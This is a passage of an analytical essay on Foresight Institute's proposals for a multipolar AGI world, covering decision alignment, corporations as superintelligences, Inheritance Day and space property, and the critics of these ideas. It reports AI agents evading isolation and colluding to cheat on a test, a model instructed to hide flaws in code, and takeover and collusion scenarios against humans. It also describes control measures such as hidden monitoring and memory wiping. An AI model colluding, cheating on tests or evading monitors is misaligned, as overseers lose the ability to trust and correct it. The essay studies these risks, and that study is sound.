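However, slavery was legal for about half of those 150 years, and it took a civil war to end it. For enslaved people, the worst case had already happened. Checks and balances protected people with some power from each other but did little for those with none. If AGIs come to hold most of the power, a well-designed balance among them could be stable and still leave humans unprotected.

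### How one person might control an AI agent

A constitution governs relations between powerful parties, but the authors apply a different framework, "decision alignment", to the relation between one person and one machine. Miller developed it with the economist Bill Tulloh. Their paper *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (2016) starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an agent may not do what a principal asks. It lists six techniques for dealing with this problem, to which the 2017 paper gives slightly different names.

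Suppose Maya asks an AI agent to buy a book and send it to her father.

- Select agent: she chooses one with good reviews from a company she trusts.
- Inspect internals: she checks that independent experts have examined the software and what it can do.
- Allow actions: she gives it her father's address and a prepaid card with £30 on it, but no access to her bank account.
- Explain request: she names the book and says that it must arrive by Friday.
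- Reward cooperation: the company gets its fee only after the book arrives.
- Monitor effects: she tracks the parcel, asks her father whether it came, and leaves a review for the next customer.

The techniques work better together. If Maya handed over her bank password, a dishonest agent could gain more by emptying her account than by earning any fee she would reasonably pay. With the prepaid card, it can still order the wrong book, but it would gain almost nothing, so a small fee should be enough to keep it honest. Miller and Tulloh point out that she doesn't need to prevent every possible harm, which would be impractical. The most important harms to prevent are those that would benefit the agent.

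Inspection and monitoring also catch problems that the other misses. The slides for a later talk, *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (Miller and Tulloh 2017), describe an experiment with voting-machine software from Ka-Ping Yee's 2007 dissertation. The program had only about 400 lines of deliberately simple code, but none of the expert reviewers, who included Miller, found all three malicious bugs. Testing can catch an error that looks correct to someone reading the code, while reading can catch a line that misbehaves only when a variable equals 72,374,928, which testers would almost certainly miss.

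Peterson and colleagues write that this approach, like formal proofs, "is independent of the intelligence of the agent". That is plausible for the £30 limit, provided the computer enforces it, but much less plausible for the other techniques. A cleverer agent is more likely to fool an inspector, fake a delivery receipt or persuade Maya to raise the limit. She also can't remove the harms that would benefit the agent unless she knows what it wants. She can guess that a human thief wants money, but an AGI might have picked up a goal in training that she would never think of.

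### Are corporations good practice for AGI?

As evidence that such arrangements can handle AGI, the paper argues that corporations and states are already superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, they have diverse interests, and civilization has survived them "largely successfully".

Yudkowsky had criticised this comparison a year earlier in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, which Peterson and colleagues cite. A corporation is superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a better aircraft than any one of its engineers. But a company the size of Microsoft that took up Go in 2010 could have done little better than appoint its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Corporations also think no faster than their employees and can't redesign their employees' brains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*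 calls them superintelligent only in a limited sense, and notes that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for groups much more powerful than today's.

Peterson and colleagues concede the point about speed but think the resemblance is close enough for discussing risk. They could have added that civilization can do more than pool its Go players. It often overcomes its weaknesses by inventing something, though this usually takes years. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by a London company, beat one of the world's best Go players.

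Yudkowsky's more damaging criticism is that society can control corporations for reasons that may not apply to AGIs. Each corporation faces governments, rivals and alliances of rivals, all made up of humans who think as fast as its own staff do. Its managers can go to prison for what it does, and even a ruthless company's staff would object to a plan that would kill them. An AGI might think far faster than anyone trying to restrain it and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. If it became strong enough, it would not need to bargain, because it could destroy the other side and use the materials. The fact that we have survived corporations is therefore weak evidence that we would survive AGIs, unless the AGIs restrain each other.

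### What could go wrong without a takeover?

Even a stable balance might end badly. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom argued that unrestrained competition could slowly eliminate what people value. Beings that spend time on art, play and friendship might lose ground to beings that only work, and those might eventually lose to machines with no conscious experience. This could happen without anyone seizing power or breaking a rule. Bostrom thought only a singleton could reliably prevent it.

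Peterson and colleagues don't answer this argument directly. Their general reply to proposals for a singleton is that suddenly replacing the current system would be unlikely to serve large numbers of people, so it's better to prevent that. But this reply doesn't rule out Bostrom's slow decline.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a faster decline in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies automate their management because their competitors are doing it. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast and in ways too complicated for people to follow. Everyone benefits at first. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air, and by then people depend on the companies too much to stop them. Every trade may be voluntary, yet the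 result is like the poisoned river on the scale of the whole planet. This is a serious problem for the claim that voluntary exchange tends to be good for everyone.

The authors could reply that better laws would make companies pay for the damage, and that people who owned capital would have more influence over what the companies made. Both would help, if people could still understand the economy well enough to write and enforce the laws.

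Each AGI also has to be aligned with someone. If a hundred people each own an AGI and none of the AGIs does what its owner wants, the AGIs may reach a peaceful agreement that leaves out all hundred people. Decentralization makes the goal much easier to state, because each AGI has to follow one owner's wishes instead of serving the good of humanity, but building a machine that reliably follows those wishes is no easier.

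### Do AIs check each other or collude?

The plan depends on AIs restraining other AIs, and there is some evidence that they can. In December 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told GPT-4 to hide flaws in code and found that a weaker model, GPT-3.5, could help catch them.

There is also evidence of collusion. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, cite work by the economist Emilio Calvano and others, whose pricing algorithms learned in simulated markets to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents from a single developer, OpenAI, managed to communicate although they were meant to be isolated from each other, and cooperated to cheat on a test.

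Most of that activity came from a single internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). Peterson and colleagues propose AGIs with different owners and different goals, so this wasn't a test of their proposal. It does show that having many agents isn't enough. If thousands of customers rent copies of the same model, the world may look multipolar but contain very few independent minds.

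Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a detailed proposal for governing large numbers of agents. They use "AGI" for a system that can do any task humans routinely do, which is a lower bar than in the 2017 paper. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could have written alone. People might not notice when such a network became generally intelligent.

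They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market where agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would work in a controlled environment with limited access to the outside world. Each would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. Before doing risky work, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously. Software would search the record of transactions for signs of collusion. Circuit breakers could slow or halt the market, and taxes would discourage anyone from accumulating a dangerous amount of computing power.

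Much of this resembles decision alignment, including the principle of least authority. But Tomašev and colleagues would hide how the monitoring system works from the agents so they couldn't game it, whereas Foresight wanted its active shield designed in the open so everyone could trust it. Their market also has a central directory and someone with the power to stop nearly all activity. They discuss how to balance central and decentralized oversight, but whoever holds the power to stop activity would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to control the whole system.

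The protection also depends on the layers failing independently. If each of the four missed one attack in ten, and did so independently of the others, only one attack in 10,000 would get past them all. But if the agents, the overseers and the AI judges all ran on the same model, a single trick might defeat several layers at once. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences need largely uncorrelated failures. They also require every agent in the market to be individually aligned, so their proposal supplements the work of aligning single AIs.

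## What stake would people keep, and how did Foresight's answer change after 2017?

In the 2017 paper, Peterson and colleagues make a case for civilization but acknowledge that it serves people only while they have skill or capital to trade. They expect AGI to leave human skill with little or no economic value, and many people own no capital. These people could live among perfectly balanced AGIs that never used force on anyone and still be unable to buy food.

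The 2017 paper proposes giving everyone capital. It predicts that an economy that productive would grow very fast, and compares it to one described by the economist Robin Hanson that doubles in weeks. If it doubled every four weeks and investments kept pace, £100 would become about £800,000 in a year. Even a small stake might be enough to live on, provided people had it before the growth began.

### Inheritance Day

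Peterson and colleagues would rather distribute resources that nobody owns yet than have governments redistribute existing capital, because its owners would resist. Most land on Earth already has an owner, so they look to space. Drexler had proposed in 1986 that humanity choose one day, Inheritance Day, and give everyone alive on it an equal, permanent and tradeable share of the unclaimed resources in space. Later generations would get nothing directly, so parents would have to provide for them out of their own shares.

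People have usually acquired empty land by homesteading, that is, by occupying and developing it. Peterson and colleagues consider this wasteful. If ten companies each spend a billion dollars racing to the same asteroid, nine of them get nothing for their money. Handing out the titles first avoids the race.

They also appeal to the Coase theorem, which holds that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will lead to an efficient use of resources, whoever owned them first. A retired teacher with a claim on an asteroid can sell it to a mining company. This deals with the worry that equal shares would go to people who can't use them. But "efficient" only means that nobody can gain without someone else losing, and a world where one person owns everything can meet that standard. Bargaining isn't free either, and a company might need the consent of eight billion part-owners before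 it could mine anything.

The authors expect some people to make foolish deals early on, so they would release a little of each share immediately and hold the rest in trust, as wealthy parents do for young children. The risk is real, since many Russians sold their freely tradeable privatisation vouchers cheaply after the government issued them in 1992. But a single trustee for all of humanity would control most of what people owned in space, which fits poorly with the paper's argument against centralization. Poland, which the authors also cite, offers a better model. It spread newly privatised companies among competing investment funds, and 27 million people received vouchers for those funds.

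Peterson and colleagues say that defining an equal share is an unsolved problem because people value different things. Two people can use the rule "I cut, you choose". For larger groups, the paper cites a method that Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published in 2016, which guarantees that nobody prefers anyone else's portion. But for n people it could need up to n^n^n^n^n^n steps, far too many for eight billion people. An approach like the Polish model could avoid this problem. If everyone holds the same number of shares in every fund, nobody has to compare one asteroid with another, though somebody still has to manage the funds.

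The paper criticizes continual redistribution because it appears to reward people for having more children. A single Inheritance Day could also create this incentive, because if governments announced it two years ahead, couples would have a strong reason to have a baby before it. To avoid this, governments would have to choose a date that had already passed.

### How much would a share be worth?

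The paper quotes a calculation by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, that one galaxy would provide "50 personal star systems for every human alive today". That is about right for a large galaxy. The world had about 7.5 billion people in 2017, so 50 each would require 375 billion systems. Estimates for the Milky Way range from 100 to 400 billion stars, and the low estimate gives about 13 stars per person. There are also fewer systems than stars, because many stars come in pairs or larger groups.

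According to the same quotation, humanity loses 50 galaxies per second to its political quarrels. That can't be right, because at that rate the 100 billion galaxies Tallinn mentions would be gone in 63 years.

Distance matters more than the number of stars. Nothing can reach even the nearest star in less than four years, and the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. An owner could sell a claim to a star long before anybody arrived, but buyers would compare it with other investments. If money elsewhere doubled every month, the nearest star would have to be worth about £2 quadrillion on arrival to justify paying £1 for it today. So the fast growth that makes capital valuable would make most claims to stars almost worthless at first. Growth couldn't continue at that pace for four years, because the Sun's whole output is only about 44 doublings above what humanity uses now. Distant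 stars would become more attractive once growth slowed, but that would be too late for somebody who had lost a job in the first year.

The valuable part of the inheritance would therefore be in the solar system, where others will want it too. *How to make the future better*, an essay on AI and the long-term future, mentions a billionfold increase in energy and warns that a country or company could grab unowned resources there, turning a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. This risk is a good reason to settle ownership early, but it also makes the paper look too hopeful about politics. Peterson and colleagues expect less opposition because nobody would lose property, yet the leading country would lose its chance to take nearly everything.

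A basic income could support people in the meantime. Peterson and colleagues treat it as a separate policy that governments could adopt with or without Inheritance Day.

### Who would enforce the titles?

The paper doesn't mention the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 100 countries have joined. The treaty forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, occupation or any other means. Lawyers dispute what this means for private owners, but a title to an asteroid is of little use unless a government enforces it, and a government that enforced titles to whole asteroids would be acting much like a sovereign. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own what they extract from an asteroid, but not the asteroid itself. Inheritance Day would probably need a new treaty.

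Even a treaty might not restrain an AGI. Drexler made his proposal conditional on active shields that protect people from aggression and theft, so people's stake depends on the same shields that Peterson and colleagues didn't know how to deploy safely.

The post *on owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property will survive superintelligence. It attributes the belief that people will soon be able to exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies to a lack of imagination. A comment on the post defends the survival of property rights as one possibility among several. If AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. But developers might build AIs that follow the spirit of a company's instructions without trying to redistribute the world's wealth, and then ownership might continue.

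Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about a misaligned AI. He models an acquisitive superintelligence and finds that it stops short of taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions". One idea he uses is an all-encompassing interest. A ruler who lives off the same population year after year does better by taking part of what they produce than by ruining them. This argument works for farmers but is much less reassuring for people whose work is worthless, because their land and machines would produce just as much after the ruler seized them. Thompson also uses competition between jurisdictions, which fits Foresight's plan better, since people might move their property to whichever AGI treated owners best.

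LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends keeping liberal institutions through the transition. It compares today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that only a radical break could avert them. Property, contract and democracy helped produce industrial growth and steered countries away from its worst outcomes. The comparison is useful, but nineteenth-century workers had leverage when they went on strike because their employers needed their labor. After AGI, owners might not need workers, so a strike might have little effect.

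### *Gaming the Future*

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann developed their ideas in a book, *Gaming the Future*, which Foresight had put online by 2022. Duettmann (2024) began posting a simpler, updated version on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, and chapters continued to appear into 2025. The book keeps the paper's main ideas, including secure computing, the active shield, and checks and balances among AIs, but has much more on how people and machines could cooperate.

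Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the original last chapter, takes a more cautious position on ownership in space than choosing a day and dividing the universe equally. It expects negotiations over property in space to have "no single unambiguous path ahead". It also lists "a property rights regime" among the suggestions already made, but the updated version of that passage leaves the regime out.

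The last chapter also considers whether any inheritance could last, and quotes Hanson's argument that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence. Income can't keep doubling every century for a million years, because it would grow by a factor of about 10 to the power 3,000, and the galaxy has only about 10 to the power 70 atoms. Population can always grow enough to catch up with income. Under Tallinn's figures, a family that doubled in number every 30 years would go within 180 years from 50 star systems per person to less than one, while a family that stayed the same size would keep its 50. The chapter accepts this, but argues that subsistence needn't involve suffering, especially for minds that enjoy their work, and that people who choose not to expand could remain in large pockets of wealth. They would still need someone to protect those pockets from neighbours who chose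 to expand.

The book warns that fear of a rival's AGI could start a war. Foresight Institute argues that this could happen even if AGI is impossible, because a government only has to believe that its rival will soon have it. Stopping AGI development would not be enough to prevent such a war, because the rival would also have to convince everyone that it wasn't building an AGI.

Duettmann wants a balance of power that repairs itself. In *Skim the Manual*, Duettmann (2025) gives the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 as a model, because outside powers guaranteed the Holy Roman Empire's constitution and anyone injured could call on them. She names these powers as France and Spain, but the second was Sweden. The example is less encouraging than she suggests, because a guarantor strong enough to stop a power grab may also be strong enough to carry one out. In 1681 France seized Strasbourg, a free city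 of the Empire, despite having promised to defend the Empire's constitution.

### Can people go on earning a living?

The 2017 paper offered almost no hope for human skill, but the book offers more. AI assistants could find trading partners, negotiate with them and carry out the agreement, so people could make many deals that are now too much trouble. Suppose Alice and Bob can each read the code of the other's assistant. Bob can then check in advance that Alice's assistant will release her half of a project when his half arrives, so he doesn't have to trust her. People might also use neurotechnology to become more capable themselves.

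Even if AIs become better than people at everything, the authors argue, both sides might still gain from trade. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it is correct. But it promises less than people often think. Suppose that a day's work produces the following:

| | Pages translated | Chip designs |
|---|---|---|
| AI server | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ben | 10 | 0.1 |

In the time it takes to translate a page, the server could do a tenth of a chip design, while Ben could do only a hundredth. So Ben should translate. If he charges a twentieth of a design per page, ten pages earn him half a design, five times what he could have designed himself in that time. The server's owner would have had to give up a whole design to get those pages, so both gain.

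Now suppose AI has made chip designs so abundant that one costs £2. Ben's half a design is worth £1. He can never earn more than £2 a day, because above that price the owner would use the server to translate instead. If food and rent cost £5, Ben can't live on his wages, even though he is better off making each trade than refusing it. AI companies may also raise his costs by bidding for the same land and electricity.

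Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where one country is better than its neighbour at making both hot dogs and buns. It still gains from trade, but it saves one hour of work out of 26. He also points out that a buyer will pay your price only if nobody else sells the same thing for less.

### Orangutans, cats and citizens

The revised chapter on AI drew one comment in its first nine months on LessWrong. The commenter pointed out that voluntary exchange has been great for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do things people can't, yet this hasn't given them a place in the economy, and people have taken most of what they had. Merging with machines wouldn't necessarily help either, because the best chess player is a computer, not a human working with one.

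The book comes closest to an answer where it attributes the mistreatment of animals to the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. Unlike orangutans, people can negotiate boundaries with AIs in advance, but they would still need someone to enforce those agreements.

The commenter also objects that people make predictable mistakes, so they can consent to deals that harm them. An AGI could learn which offer would persuade Ben to exchange his inheritance for a year of entertainment. To block bad deals and allow good ones, somebody has to work out what is good for people. That is a large part of the alignment problem, which the voluntary approach was supposed to avoid. The 2017 paper had already conceded part of this objection by putting most of each person's inheritance in trust. The trust pays out on a fixed schedule, so it needs no theory of human welfare, but it doesn't protect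 the money once it has been paid out.

The blogger Peter McCluskey responded to the original book in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). He expects AIs to cooperate better with each other than with people, because they can exchange ideas directly and settle a negotiation in seconds. He argues that the American constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. He compares people to cats, which have been remarkably good at getting humans to feed them, house them and pay their vets, but can't stop humans from cooperating to have them spayed.

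McCluskey also asks what "voluntary" means. Computers produce heat, and enough of them could make the Earth too hot for people, but it is unclear whether an AI that only runs computers on its own property would be doing anything to others without their consent. The book acknowledges that people will have to negotiate the meaning of voluntarism, but this leaves the least powerful party with the most to fear from the definition.

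He rejects the book's view that AIs sharing one goal would repeat the failures of Soviet planning, because a company can give every employee the same goal without planning every employee's day. But he doesn't fully agree with Foresight's critics either, and doubts Yudkowsky's prediction that AGIs would quickly merge their goals. He finds more promise in Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion, such as using many different AIs as critics, wiping their memories between tasks and telling each one only what it needs to know. He gives these a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

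Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no AI seizes power. This is a problem for Inheritance Day, which treats capital as a replacement for labour. Property needs a state to protect it, and a state that gets nearly all its revenue from AI companies could tax away everyone else's inheritance without much fear of the consequences. States already protect pensioners, who live on capital without working, but pensioners vote and those states still depend on other people's work.

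### From the book to the grants

In 2024 Foresight held a workshop on cryptography, security and multipolar scenarios for AGI. When Duettmann reissued the book that October, she presented it as background to Foresight's AI grants and to d/acc, a movement named after an idea of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't need a central authority, which is much the same as what Foresight proposed in its 2017 paper.

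Duettmann restated the case in a 2025 post, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She lists four risks of a multipolar world. More people could launch attacks that threaten civilization, and some AGI might always be attempting a takeover. Everyone could get stuck making choices that are sensible individually but harm the group. The United States might also lose its chance to spread Enlightenment values while it leads.

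She lists seven risks for a unipolar world, including a permanent lock-in of one group's values, ruthless people fighting their way to the top, a single point of failure, and rivals who attack before the takeover is complete. She concludes that multipolar AI "might very well turn out to be the lesser evil". That may be true, but she doesn't estimate how likely or how bad each risk is, so listing seven risks for a unipolar world and four for a multipolar one doesn't show which is worse. She claims only that multipolar scenarios deserve more attention, and the list supports that.

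A commenter on her post suggested another kind of stake people might keep. Two superintelligences could each be far too strong for humanity to defeat, but so evenly matched that human help would decide a conflict between them. Both would then have a reason to treat people well. People would lose this advantage as soon as one superintelligence pulled ahead or the two made peace.

Duettmann also asks how to stop AI agents from gradually disempowering people, which is the nearest she comes to answering Kulveit and colleagues. She suggests specialised AI tools that help human scientists, built as open source so that they can work together. These might keep researchers involved in science for longer, though they wouldn't provide an income for anyone else. The question of capital survives in the post as one item in a list of things to consider: whether people should rethink property rights to protect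 humans in an AI economy. She also discussed space law and property rights on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*

Foresight was then offering $3 million to $5 million a year in grants for secure AI and neurotechnology, and wanted open-source projects that could grow quickly. The post lists fundable work such as isolating software components, AI forecasters, and encrypted AI models that several organisations can train without seeing each other's data. Foresight also offered a $1 million prize for "lo-fi" brain emulation, which would use recordings of an animal's behaviour and brain activity to predict what it does, without mapping every connection in its brain. Duettmann hopes that better brain interfaces and emulated minds could eventually narrow the gap between people and AIs, though she calls this the most speculative part of the programme.

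In July 2026 Foresight Institute's website listed Secure AI first among its six focus areas, followed by neurotechnology, longevity biotechnology, nanotechnology, space and "Existential Hope". It still advertised grants, prizes and *Gaming the Future*, along with a programme of "AI Nodes".
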